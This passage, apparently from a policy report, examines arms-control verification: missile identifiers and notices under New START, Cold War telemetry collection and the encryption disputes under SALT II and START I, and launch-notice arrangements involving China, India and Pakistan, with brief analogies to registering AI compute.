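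Now suppose that Russia never sends the notice due by 7 April. American records still show 27 deployed missiles at the base and list missile 4417 as in storage. In June the base receives another launcher and loads a second missile, and Russia sends a notice reporting one more deployed missile, for a total of 29. The Americans expected 28. They discover that a notice is missing because the June notice accurately gives the total as well as the change.

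Russia could falsify that total as well. It would have to write 28 in the June notice and leave one missile out of the deployed column in the September list and in every six-monthly list after that. It would also have to declare one launcher too few, since the number of deployed ICBMs by definition equals the number of launchers that hold them. An inspector who read the number 4417 beside a launcher would have found a missile that Russia had declared to be in a storage building.

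Other omissions cause other contradictions. If Russia announces that 4417 has left the factory but not that it has reached the base, the records still show it in transit after 30 days, and the Americans can ask where it is. If Russia skips the exit notice, a weapon with a previously unreported number appears at a base with no record of how it got there. If the completion notice is missing, 4417 is still counted among Russia's weapons, and Russia may have to explain why nobody can find it.

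None of this would prove that Russia had cheated, because people mistype numbers and some mistakes are certain among thousands of messages a year. The rules let the receiving side ask for clarification and required the sender to answer, and there was a form for correcting an earlier message. Messages carried serial numbers that ran in order and restarted every year, so the receiving center could tell if a message had been lost on the way, but not if the sender had never written it.

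The other government could check the lists against the notices, although the same government wrote both. Once a missile had been declared, a false entry about it was hard to maintain, because it had to agree with every later notice and list that covered the missile, with satellite pictures, and with whatever an inspector might read off a canister.

### What the account could not show

The treaty left some weapons out of the data exchanges. New START used "warhead" as a counting unit and did not give physical warheads their own numbers. Warheads stored in bunkers did not appear in the data at all. Warheads on missiles were exempt from the five-day rule, so either side could mount more of them in April without reporting them until the September list. The treaty also did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons. By 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*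 (2022), American officials were also complaining about new kinds of long-range Russian weapons that would not count under the treaty.

Each country applied its own identifiers, without a seal or tag from the other side, so in principle Russia could have put the same number on two missiles. Inspectors would uncover the fraud if they found the number somewhere other than its recorded location, but they might miss it if the second missile stayed out of their sight.

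A missile that Russia never declared would not create any inconsistency in the data. Russia would send no exit notice, assign no number and report no arrival, and the totals for every declared base would still add up. The annex did not require consecutive numbers, so a gap in the sequence would not reveal the missile.

Under START I, American monitors were also stationed permanently at the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Russians had to tell them the number of each new mobile missile before it left. New START replaced the monitors with the 48-hour notice. The George W. Bush administration had already left them out of its 2008 proposal for a successor treaty, and Russia rebuffed a later American attempt to bring them back. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, defended the change in remarks quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He said the monitors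 dated from a time when Americans worried about large hidden stocks of spare missiles and launchers, and that the worry had proved groundless.

Brooks may well have been right about Russia, but the notice was still a weaker check than the monitors. It helped satellites confirm the exits that Russia chose to announce. A person at the gate would also have seen the ones it did not. (Neither arrangement would have caught a missile from a second, secret factory.)

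More inspections would not have closed the gap. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, whom the Center also quotes, calculated the odds of detecting a different kind of cheating, in which Russia puts extra warheads on 10% of its declared missiles. If the Americans choose sites at random, each inspection has a 90% chance of missing the violation. Ten inspections would all miss it with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the Americans have roughly a two-in-three chance of catching it within a year. If Russia cheats on 20% of its missiles, that chance rises to about 89%. But the Americans can choose only from the list of declared sites, so they would never inspect a missile kept at a site that isn't on it, however many inspections they carried out.

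Hiding a missile would still have been difficult. A missile needs a launcher, a trained crew and a place for repairs, and the usual sites for all of these were declared. Inspectors at declared bases also checked for undeclared items, so a secret missile would have needed a separate support system, built where satellites might notice it. The treaty also banned concealment that impeded satellite verification, though it allowed ordinary shelters and cover at ICBM bases.

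Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, told the Senate that Russia could not cheat on a militarily significant scale, though American officials never claimed that they would find every hidden missile. He cited the treaty's checks and the ability of American forces to survive an attack and respond. Gates was arguing for ratification, so he had an interest in sounding confident, but his second reason holds up well. A few extra missiles would have gained Russia little against an opponent with hundreds of its own, many of them on submarines at sea. That argument applies less easily to a register of AI chips. If one undeclared data center could train a model as capable as the best declared models, a small gap in the register could matter a great deal.

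## Telemetry sharing and the fight over encryption

A list of numbered missiles shows how many a country has and where it keeps them, but not how much weight a missile can carry or how many warheads it can release. Engineers learn these things from telemetry, the readings that a test missile radios to the ground because it rarely survives the flight intact. A rival with an antenna in the right place can record the signals too. The United States and the Soviet Union recorded each other's telemetry for about three decades before START I required them to share it.

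### What the readings reveal

In the late 1970s a Soviet ICBM sent about 50 channels of telemetry during a test, according to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), an article that relies mostly on unnamed American officials. According to *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA), American analysts wanted to know how powerful a Soviet missile's engines were, what fuel they burned, how far the missile could fly, how accurate it was and how much it could lift.

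Arms control negotiators cared most about the last of these. A missile's throw-weight is the weight it can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the machinery that releases them. No instrument measures it directly, but an analyst can calculate it from the acceleration and the fuel flow. A rocket's acceleration equals its thrust divided by its mass, so with steady thrust the missile accelerates faster as it burns fuel and gets lighter. If the engine produces an acceleration of a₁ at one moment and a₂ at a later one, then:

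mass at the first moment = fuel burned in between × a₂ ÷ (a₂ − a₁)

Suppose the last stage burns 10 tonnes of fuel while its acceleration rises from 20 to 40 metres per second squared. The missile's mass has then fallen from 20 tonnes to 10. If the fuel runs out at that point and the empty stage weighs 2 tonnes, the throw-weight is 8 tonnes. Without the fuel flow data, the analyst would know only that the mass had halved. One of Robinson's officials gave this same example and warned that losing fuel flow data would make it hard to determine a missile's range, throw-weight and launch weight.

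Acceleration data also helps analysts count warheads. Many long-range missiles carry a dispensing mechanism, a small powered platform that releases re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads on their way down through the atmosphere) one after another. The platform changes speed between releases and gets lighter with each one, so a detailed record of its motion shows how many releases it made. The record can also show simulated releases, in which the platform makes the same movements but releases nothing.

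### How each side listened

Soviet ICBMs were tested on flights east from Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific. The NSA therefore ran a listening station on Shemya, an Alaskan island within reach of the impact area. In 1967 it installed a system there called HARDBALL, which usually used four large antennas under a protective dome. Navy aircraft flew from the same island. According to Bernard, two converted ships also sailed to the Pacific several times a year when the Americans expected a test.

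American stations in Iran covered the start of the flight. Robinson reports that Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said they had kept a 24-hour watch on Soviet tests and alerted satellites and aircraft. The United States lost the stations early in 1979. Graham was campaigning against SALT II and called the administration's claims about verification a fraud, but a station near the launch site was clearly hard to replace, because an antenna in Alaska cannot receive signals from a missile that is still below its horizon.

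The Soviet Union could do much of its listening from international waters, because American missiles often took off beside an ocean or came down in one. In 1960 a Soviet trawler called the Vega appeared at an American missile test and later off the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. The Press' *U.S. Missile Tests* (1960) noted that it had a legal right to be at the test. Such ships became common off Cape Canaveral and other test sites during the 1960s, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Russian Spy Ship off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories* (2017). Soviet shipyards built them to trawler designs, whose insulated fish compartments had plenty of room for electronics.

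Intercepted recordings were unlabeled, so analysts first had to establish that a signal was telemetry and match it to a test. They then had to work out what each channel measured and how the Soviet engineers had encoded the numbers. From the early 1980s, an NSA computer system called RISSMAN processed such tapes every day, often around the clock. The work was expensive, but an NSA analyst quoted by The Space Review had put the value of one good intercept at five million dollars in the 1950s.

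### What SALT II allowed

SALT I, the first agreement from the arms limitation talks, prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded verification by national technical means, but it did not mention telemetry. When American monitors found that the Soviet Union had encrypted some of its test data, the United States complained in the compliance commission, and according to Robinson the encryption stopped for a time.

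Encryption scrambles the readings so that only someone with the key can use them. One of Robinson's officials said Soviet engineers used a one-time code, which was "all but impossible" to break. On 29 July 1978 the Soviets tested an SS-18, their heaviest missile, and encrypted much of its telemetry. American negotiators spent that autumn asking for a ban on the practice.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko in Geneva in December 1978. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Vance (1978) wrote on 22 December that he understood Gromyko to have accepted the day before that neither side would withhold telemetry if doing so impeded verification. But Gromyko had not conceded that withholding telemetry could ever impede verification, and he had not directly withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to it. He proposed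 leaving disputes to the commission.

Vance wanted at least one agreed example, so the next day he told Gromyko that encryption like that of 29 July would break even the Soviet version of the rule. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978) reports that Gromyko "did not contradict" this and promised to recommend the revised wording to the Politburo. The American understanding of the rule therefore rested partly on Gromyko not having objected.

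On 21 December, while the ministers were in Geneva, the Soviet Union tested another SS-18 and again encoded its signals. The Carter administration warned Moscow that the new rule would prohibit the encoding used in that test, but had received no reply by the end of January, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (Burt, 1979). Officials in Washington disagreed about how much the encoding mattered, and some accused Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, of exaggerating the importance of the data and setting back the treaty.

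The version of SALT II that the two presidents signed in June 1979 let each side encrypt telemetry except when "such denial impedes verification" of the treaty, but it did not list the readings that verification required. Soviet negotiators argued, reasonably, that they could encrypt accuracy data, for example, because the treaty did not limit accuracy. The Americans had another way of estimating accuracy and were not very worried about losing those readings. They worried more about the other channels, because nobody outside the Soviet program could tell whether an encrypted channel carried accuracy data or fuel flow.

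If the United States had asked for a list of channels that had to stay open, Soviet engineers would have learned from it which readings American analysts depended on, and its omissions would have given them clues to what the analysts could find out by other means. A complaint about a particular test had the same drawback, because the United States would have had to explain what it could no longer calculate in order to show that encryption had impeded verification. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and came to oppose the treaty, called the December 1978 deal a "Catch 22."

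Robinson's officials also said the Soviet Union was developing a "tape bucket", a capsule that would record the readings on board instead of sending them by radio. It would drop away after a stage had finished and come down by parachute with a homing beacon so that Soviet crews could collect the tape. American antennas would have no readings to intercept. The officials were unsure whether anyone had tested it on an ICBM, and the story appeared while the Senate was fighting over the treaty. But the negotiators of START I later took the idea seriously enough to ban it.

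### The accusation and the reply

In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was violating SALT II's rule on telemetry encryption (Reagan Library, 1984). A second report repeated the finding a year later (Reagan Library, 1985). According to a list of alleged violations printed in the Congressional Record, the Soviet Union encrypted 95 to 100 percent of the telemetry from some missiles.

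The Soviet Union argued in the negotiations that the rule let it encrypt whatever was not needed for verification, and it later accused the United States of violations too. Nobody outside the two governments could check the American percentages, and the Senate had never approved the treaty. But if the American figures were right, the Soviet Union was encrypting nearly everything, which was far more than its own argument could justify. SALT II restricted increases in missiles' launch weight and throw-weight, and some of the 50 or so channels must have carried data relevant to those limits.

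The dispute also showed that "impedes verification" was a poor standard for everyday use, because each government could judge for itself whether encryption impeded verification, and neither could prove the other wrong without disclosing intelligence. START I reversed the rule by making open telemetry the default and listing the exceptions.

### A signal too weak to read

While negotiators were drafting the new rules, American intelligence officials looked for ways around them. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, has since declassified several of its memos from 1990.

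The draft treaty would have required missiles to transmit their telemetry with at least one watt of power. Martin Faga, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, objected to this minimum in a memo to the Director of Central Intelligence (*DNRO-DCI Memo Re*, 1990). Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A listening post that can just read a 10-watt signal from 3,000 kilometres away would have to be within about 950 kilometres (3,000 divided by the square root of 10) to read a 1-watt signal equally well, or use an antenna with ten times the area. The testing side can put receivers close to the flight path, so a weak signal causes it little difficulty. A Soviet missile could therefore have broadcast every reading without encryption or jamming, as the rules required, but too weakly for American receivers to read.

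Faga asked for two changes. The first would have required both sides to keep to their "current practices" on signal power and other signal characteristics. This would have preserved what the United States could already collect and avoided what he called "future cost growth", presumably the price of more sensitive equipment. The second was an exchange of telemetry data, in case conditions for collecting it changed.

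The National Reconnaissance Office's memo *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (29 November 1990) rated the data that the United States collected from Soviet tests as "adequate but not robust". Quality varied during a flight and from one launch to the next. Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director, wanted to negotiate detailed technical parameters from the start. The NRO supplied some when the National Security Council staff asked for them (the government has blacked out the numbers), but it preferred a general duty to keep broadcasts "sufficient" for the other side to monitor the treaty. If conditions changed, the two governments would hold technical talks and adjust. A fixed number is easier to enforce, but a party can satisfy it and still defeat its purpose. A general duty covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet, though it leads to more arguments about what it means.

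The parties could still encrypt telemetry from some missiles, which left another loophole. Some officials feared that the Soviet Union would secretly test improvements to a missile in service by launching its upper stages on the first stage of an exempt missile. They suggested extending the encryption ban to every stage of every ballistic missile. In the National Reconnaissance Office's *Data Denial Agreement Implications* (1990), Faga urged caution. Under the American position, only first stages counted as treaty items in surprise inspections of suspected sites. If upper stages counted too, Soviet inspectors might gain access to smaller spaces, including some in buildings that housed American spy satellites.

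The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) also wanted to protect its own launches, because it planned to use rocket motors like those in the third stage of the Minuteman III missile to lift satellites into higher orbits. Its *Data Denial Agreement* (1990) therefore asked to exempt telemetry from satellites and other payloads after they had separated from the last booster stage. It conceded that a broader exemption, starting at launch, would increase the risk of secret Soviet development. The United States wanted access to Soviet telemetry while keeping some of its own secret, which limited how strict a rule it could propose.

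In the final treaty, Article X prohibits "any activity that denies full access to telemetric information". It sets no minimum power and does not refer to current practices, so it is closer to the NRO's general duty. It also includes the telemetry exchange that Faga had requested. The Soviet Union had long resisted this exchange, and its refusal was still a major open issue late in the negotiations, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview with Rowny.

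### What START I required during a flight

Article X, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, begins by requiring telemetry from every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM. The testing side had to take measurements on board and broadcast all of them, but it could choose what to measure. A country could therefore have left out the fuel flow instrument, so the treaty needed other rules to deal with that.

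The article then prohibited four ways of denying access: encryption, jamming, sending the signal in a narrow beam, and encapsulation, the "tape bucket" of 1979, which means storing readings on board in a capsule or re-entry vehicle for later recovery. The testing side also could not broadcast data about the missile's stages or dispensing mechanism from a re-entry vehicle. Otherwise it could have moved the important readings there, because it did not have to explain the format of broadcasts from re-entry vehicles.

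Each side could encrypt or encapsulate data on up to 11 flight tests a year in total. No more than four of these could involve any one type of missile that had flown with a dispensing mechanism, and a flight that used both methods counted twice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* gives the further conditions:

| | Encapsulation | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
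| Which missiles | Any type, within the yearly limits | Retired and former types, and up to two flights a year of one type still in service |
| Which data | Re-entry vehicle readings from the plasma phase | Readings from the front section after it had separated |
| What stayed open | Readings from before and after the plasma phase, where possible | Everything about the stages and the dispensing mechanism |

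During the plasma phase, a re-entry vehicle moves through the atmosphere so fast that a layer of charged gas forms around it and blocks its radio, so only an on-board recording can preserve the readings. The American Minuteman II had a special exemption because its designers had built it to store re-entry data throughout the flight, and the United States did not want to pay for a redesign.

A country that wanted to encrypt data from a missile type still in service had to name the type at least 30 days before the first flight with encrypted data. It had to keep that choice until it retired the type, so it could not switch the exception to whichever new missile it most wanted to hide. The exception never covered the stages, so a country could not use it to hide the performance of borrowed upper stages in a launch that counted as a missile flight test.

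### Tapes and the key to reading them

After each test, the testing side had to hand over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast and of any encapsulated data it had recovered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the official American commentary, explains that copies were enough. If several ground stations had recorded the same signal, the testing side could merge their tapes into one. It also had to provide a written summary identifying each tape and any gaps.

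A tape is useless to someone who doesn't know how its data is arranged. (The logs of an AI training run could be just as opaque to an outsider.) The testing side therefore also had to supply interpretive data. Suppose a tape contains 40,000 bits (ones and zeros) for each second of flight. The interpretive data might specify that 8 bits make a word, that 100 words make a frame, that the missile sends 50 frames a second, and that a certain pattern of bits marks the start of each frame. A technician can then divide the stream into frames and look up word 12 in every one. If word 12 is an acceleration reading in units of half a metre per second squared, a value of 82 means that the missile was accelerating at 41 metres per second squared.

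The treaty required the testing side to give names and conversion factors for only a few readings. These were the ones needed to work out the acceleration of the stages and the dispensing mechanism, when they separated, and when the re-entry vehicles received the command to separate and came loose. For every other reading, the testing side had to describe the location and format, but it could use a label such as "element 37" without saying what the reading measured. The other side received all the numbers but had to work out for itself what most of them meant.

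The testing side also had to do part of the analysis. For each flight it supplied an acceleration profile, a table of the missile's acceleration in three dimensions with at least five entries per second and a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. Five minutes of powered flight required at least 1,500 entries. The profile had to draw on all relevant measurements, including those from ground instruments. According to the American commentary, the engineers had to supply their best estimate even if they had no measurements at all. A country could therefore leave an instrument off the missile, but it still had to provide the profile.

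The tapes and the open broadcasts checked each other. A government that altered a tape before handing it over risked being caught, because the other side might have recorded the same signal from a ship or a satellite. If the intercepted signal was faint or incomplete, the tape could fill the gaps. According to the American commentary, re-entry data was broadcast before and after the plasma phase to help the monitoring side confirm that the tapes were authentic.

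For a hypothetical Russian test on 1 March 2003 that used a new kind of tape recorder, the deadlines would have been:

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Russia demonstrates the new tapes and playback equipment |
| 28 February | Russia gives notice of the launch |
| 5 May | Russia hands over tapes, summaries, interpretive data and the acceleration profile, 65 days after the flight |
| 19 June | The United States reports missing data or a poor recording, 45 days after receiving the tapes |
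| 19 July | Russia explains the fault or, if possible, supplies new copies, 30 days after the complaint |

An honest mistake could therefore leave the United States without a readable tape for 140 days. That delay was acceptable for checking the performance of a missile that would stay in service for decades, but the tapes could not have served as a warning.

### Recorders, cassettes and the commission

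Each side also needed machines that could play the other's tapes. The first demonstrations were due within 120 days of signature, before the treaty was in force. Both governments announced that they would stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from their flight tests by the same deadline. This step was voluntary, and the American commentary distinguishes it from their legal duties.

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties met to settle problems, then had to agree on the equipment. Russia supplied tape recorders, a demodulator and cables. The American list included a tape recorder, a Panasonic video cassette recorder and a color monitor, along with a telemetry receiver and other items that the United States added as a goodwill gesture. Each side delivered and installed its machines in the other country at its own expense. The NSA used the Russian equipment to process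 Russian tapes, and three of the units went to the National Cryptologic Museum in 2017, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*.

The commission could change technical details without a formal amendment to the treaty, and the revised protocol gives a fair idea of what went wrong in practice:

- The original deadline for handing over the tapes was 50 days. The commission extended it to 65.
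- Tapes, summaries, interpretive data and acceleration profiles had to arrive together, so that nobody received a recording without its key.
- The testing side could refer to interpretive data from an earlier flight instead of sending it again. If anything had changed, the other side could ask for a complete new set within 30 days.
- The acceleration profile normally had to continue for at least ten seconds after the last re-entry vehicle was released, but it could stop earlier if the missile no longer responded to control signals. The testing side then had to give that reason.
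- Summaries no longer had to describe the contents of encrypted tracks.
- Each side could send up to 14 people for training on the other's equipment and could ask for spare parts.

Most of these changes look like fixes by two governments that wanted the exchange to work. The rule on the acceleration profile may have settled a more contentious issue, because a profile that stopped early could leave out warhead releases, but the published agreements don't record the arguments behind it. The State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) shows that the two sides also agreed never to publish their complaints about poor tapes or their requests for commission meetings on compliance. Some disagreements became public anyway, as when the United States complained in a 2005 compliance report that Russia had failed to supply all the required telemetry material for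 some tests.

### Why New START asked for less

Under START I, telemetry tapes helped to check the treaty's limit on total throw-weight and the fixed number of warheads it assigned to each type of missile. None of New START's central limits depended on telemetry, because the treaty did not limit throw-weight and inspectors could check actual warhead counts at a base.

Russia also objected that it was building new missiles and the United States was not, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported during the negotiations. A duty to share telemetry from every test would have applied equally to both countries, but American analysts would have learned about new designs while Russian analysts received more data on missiles that had been in service for years.

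As a compromise, each side supplied data on the same number of launches, up to five a year. The treaty's new commission had to agree on the number, and each country chose which of its own launches to share. According to the telemetry annex, published by the Defense Department, the two sides then had to hand over their recordings simultaneously, within 60 days of the commission's decision, so neither had to go first.

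Some of START I's telemetry provisions lapsed, but New START replaced others with narrower versions and kept a few almost unchanged.

| START I provision | Under New START |
|---|---|
| Duty to measure and broadcast on every flight test | Lapsed |
| Ban on encryption and other denial on nearly every flight | Replaced by a ban on launches that a party might offer for exchange |
| Recordings of every flight test | Replaced by recordings of up to five launches a year |
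| Description of the data format | Kept, with a complete set required for each launch |
| Names and conversion factors for key readings | Lapsed |
| Acceleration profile | Lapsed |
| Broadcast data from re-entry vehicles | Excluded from the exchange |
| Playback equipment and training | Kept, but the receiving side paid for the equipment |
| Notice of incomplete or poor recordings | Kept, and extended to faulty interpretive data |

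A country had to decide before a launch whether it might share the data. If so, its launch notice had to give the frequencies and the method of transmission, and it could not encrypt the readings covered by the exchange. For any other launch it could use "any method of denying access". When a country did share data, the other side still received a recording it could decode into numbers, but the treaty no longer required the sharing country to identify which numbers showed acceleration.

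The Senate argued about this reduction during ratification. Critics compared the new treaty with the old one, under which the parties exchanged tapes, interpretive data and acceleration profiles for every test flight, according to a 1991 State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. Some senators thought the United States was giving up its best view of new Russian missiles just as Russia was modernising its force. Supporters replied that the telemetry was not needed to verify the new limits, and that the United States would learn more about compliance from inspecting actual warheads than from flight data. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

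The supporters were right about verification, but the United States did lose intelligence, as the critics said. It probably lost more from the end of the general ban on encryption than from the missing tapes. Under START I, American ships, aircraft and satellites could collect readable signals from almost every Russian test, whatever Russia later put on a tape. Under New START, Russia could encrypt the signals from each new missile and share recordings of old ones.

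After the two governments agreed to exchange data on just one launch for the first year, The Daily Signal predicted that Russia would probably choose an ageing missile over one in development. The treaty allowed either country to do this. The parity rule required both countries to share the same number of recordings, but not equally informative ones. This limited exchange ended when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

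## Notices and data withheld: the record of noncompliance

In 2023, Russia stopped sharing telemetry and other information under New START. An outright stop is easy to see, but notices and data exchanges can also fail in less obvious ways. A country can stay out of an agreement, join and then launch a missile that the rules don't cover, or withhold promised notices until it gets something in return. The first two break no rule, so a list of violations would omit them, even though the country's rivals still don't get the notice or data they wanted.

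### China's voluntary notices

China has no launch notice agreement with the United States. In 2014 the two countries' defence ministries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, but according to Alberque and colleagues it is non-binding and requires no specific reports. It only provides a framework for negotiating voluntary exchanges.

China has agreed to much more with Russia. Most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or northeast, towards Russian territory, so Moscow wanted warning of them. The two governments signed an agreement in Beijing on 13 October 2009. It covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but only if China fires them to the west, northwest, north or northeast, or Russia fires them to the east, northeast, south or southeast. It also covers rockets that carry satellites. The launching side must give notice between 24 hours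 and 30 days before a launch, and the notice stays valid for 14 days. The notice must include the type of vehicle and the time of launch, which the 1988 US–Soviet agreement does not require. The launching side must also send a second message within 48 hours of the launch.

Unusually, the agreement also lets each side make some launches without advance notice. Each could make one in the first five years and can make two a year after that. Russian officers who see an unannounced Chinese missile therefore cannot assume that China has broken the agreement. A similar allowance might make governments more willing to accept a duty to declare AI training runs, but they would probably use it for the runs their rivals most wanted to know about.

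The compass directions in the agreement between China and Russia have become less useful since the two countries signed it. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit and could reach Russia even if China launched it away from Russia. The two governments had extended the agreement in 2020, until December 2030.

Chinese officials have given several reasons for not joining other arrangements. They say that established missile powers wrote the Hague Code of Conduct, the main international agreement on launch notices, and that it neglects developing countries with peaceful space programs. They would rather discuss the subject at the United Nations, where every state has a voice. They also refused to negotiate a naval agreement modelled on the US–Soviet one of 1972, saying it would imply that China and the United States were adversaries. A Chinese government paper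 of November 2025 condemns the "hypocritical approach" of both creating crises and calling for nuclear risks to be reduced.

Alberque and colleagues suspect that China has other motives too. Advance notice could help American intelligence prepare to observe a test. The study's summary presents this worry as one that Beijing has cited, but the main text treats it only as a possibility. Notice would also draw attention to how often China tests. In 2021 it launched more ballistic missiles in tests than the rest of the world combined. Alberque and colleagues add that China does not normally test towards the east and that American tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory. This fits the record, because China did sign an agreement with the country towards which it usually fires its ICBMs.

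On 25 September 2024 China launched an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It gave advance notice to "relevant countries", reportedly the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that it had not heard from China.

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had only short notice, according to MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026). The United States complained that it had received only a few hours' warning and that established nuclear powers normally gave more (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). China's defence ministry cited the same notice as evidence of "openness and transparency" (Xinhua, *China's advance notification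 of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026).

A few hours' notice is enough to keep a radar crew from mistaking a test for an attack if the message goes straight to them. It leaves little time for a message to pass through several ministries, and Norway's 1995 notice got lost on that kind of route. Short notice also gives foreign ships and aircraft less time to get close enough to record the missile's signals. That may be partly why China gave short notice, but there is no public evidence that it was.

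### The appeal for 24 hours' notice

On 11 August, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the United States and 40 other countries responded to the July test. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) asks every country that launches long-range missiles or space rockets to notify affected states at least 24 hours ahead. The notice should give the general type of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The statement criticises recent missile tests in the Pacific without naming China, and argues that regular notices do not restrict anyone's military development.

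China's ambassador rejected the appeal as "political", according to nonproliferation.eu's commentary *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The ambassador argued that China had given some notices voluntarily and that neither this practice nor the Hague Code could bind it. The ambassador also criticised America's record on notices.

Russia rejected the appeal as well, and its foreign ministry accused the 41 countries of showing complete disrespect for the members of the conference, RT reported.

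China was right that it had no legal duty to give 24 hours' notice. The appeal's 41 signatories all subscribe to the Hague Code, which encourages early notice but sets no deadline, so the appeal asked for more than they had promised one another. The 24-hour minimum appears in the 1988 agreement and in China's own agreement with Russia, so China has already accepted for one country the deadline that the appeal proposed for all. That makes it hard to argue that a day's notice is dangerous in itself, although China may trust Russia with information that it doesn't want to give the United States.

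### Gaps in the India–Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The following February, they agreed in Lahore to negotiate several measures to reduce the risk of war, including launch notices. They signed the notice agreement on 3 October 2005. Each country must give at least 72 hours' notice of a five-day window in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The countries send the notices through their foreign ministries and diplomatic missions, and each also warns pilots and sailors. Test missiles may not fly within 40 kilometres of the border or land within 75 kilometres of it.

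Alberque and colleagues point out that the agreement leaves out cruise missiles, anti-satellite missiles and missiles fired at aircraft. It covers submarine missiles only if they are tested on land or from a surfaced submarine. Underwater tests need no notice, although a navy has to practise them if it wants its submarines to stay hidden in wartime. The 1988 US–Soviet agreement covers underwater launches without revealing the submarine's position.

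One notice can also cover several launches. Suppose India announces a window from 1 to 5 June, and Pakistani radars detect two missiles on 3 June. Pakistani officers expected a test, but they cannot tell from the notice whether the second missile is part of it. A missile could reach Pakistan within minutes, so they would have very little time to find out. Alberque and colleagues worry that a country could hide a surprise attack behind an announced test. The ban on flying missiles near the border helps, because an officer can treat any missile heading for it as unannounced. The agreement between China and Russia deals with the problem more directly, with separate rules for launches less than five minutes apart and for launches within an hour of each other. Each side must announce these launches either as a group or one by one.

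In interviews with Alberque and colleagues between 2022 and 2025, senior officials in New Delhi and Islamabad also accused each other's countries of failing to announce tests, including tests of submarine missiles. The officials had an interest in blaming the other side, and some of the unannounced tests may have been submarine tests that the agreement exempts.

The most serious recent incident occurred on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India did not use its hotlines to tell Pakistan what had happened and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later, at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate. Pakistan needed a message within minutes of the launch. Adding cruise missiles to the agreement would not have helped, since nobody can give advance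 notice of an accident.

The agreement also does not cover China, India's other nuclear-armed neighbour and an ally of Pakistan. China gives India no launch notices, either directly or through the Hague Code.

### How Russia and the United States withheld Hague Code notices

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation dates from November 2002. It grew out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missile technology. Critics saw that group as a closed club that protected Western advantages, so its members opened the code to every country in the United Nations. Subscribers promise to notify one another of missile and space launches. Each year they also report on their programs and on the number and general type of the previous year's launches. The notices and reports are confidential.

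The code had 145 subscribers in August 2026, according to the joint statement and nonproliferation.eu. Alberque and colleagues give the number as 145 in one place and 154 in another, presumably a transposition error. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria have not joined. The number of subscribers is therefore a poor measure of the code's reach, because many subscribers have no long-range missiles to announce and several countries that have them have not joined.

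The United States subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct at the start but did not send launch notices for several years. It wanted to wait for a wider notification system, agreed with Russia in December 2000, which never started operating. Russia began sending notices under the code in 2004 but stopped in 2008, citing American noncompliance among other complaints. The United States began sending them in June 2010 to encourage Russia to resume.

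Both countries were withholding the notices to put pressure on each other. This did not raise the risk that either would mistake the other's test for an attack, because they were still announcing their ICBM and SLBM launches to each other under the 1988 agreement. The other subscribers, who had no part in the dispute, lost the information in the notices.

Russia's pressure may have worked, since Washington eventually did what Moscow had demanded. But the two presidents had signed New START in April 2010, two months before the first American notices under the code, so improving relations may explain the change just as well. It is also unclear how fully Russia has complied since then. The commentary on nonproliferation.eu describes both countries as fulfilling their obligations. Alberque and colleagues say that outsiders cannot judge, which is the safer conclusion because the notices are secret.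 The code also does not firmly define the missiles it covers, so even another subscriber might struggle to show that a notice was missing.

### How New START stopped

New START broke down in stages. The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and the United States and Russia never resumed them. Most of the dates below come from the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) and from the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024. Both are US government documents, so they present Russia's actions as violations.

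| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2020 | Russia gives notice for the last time that it will send inspectors to the United States |
| June 2022 | The United States is ready to receive Russian inspectors again |
| August 2022 | Russia refuses an American inspection |
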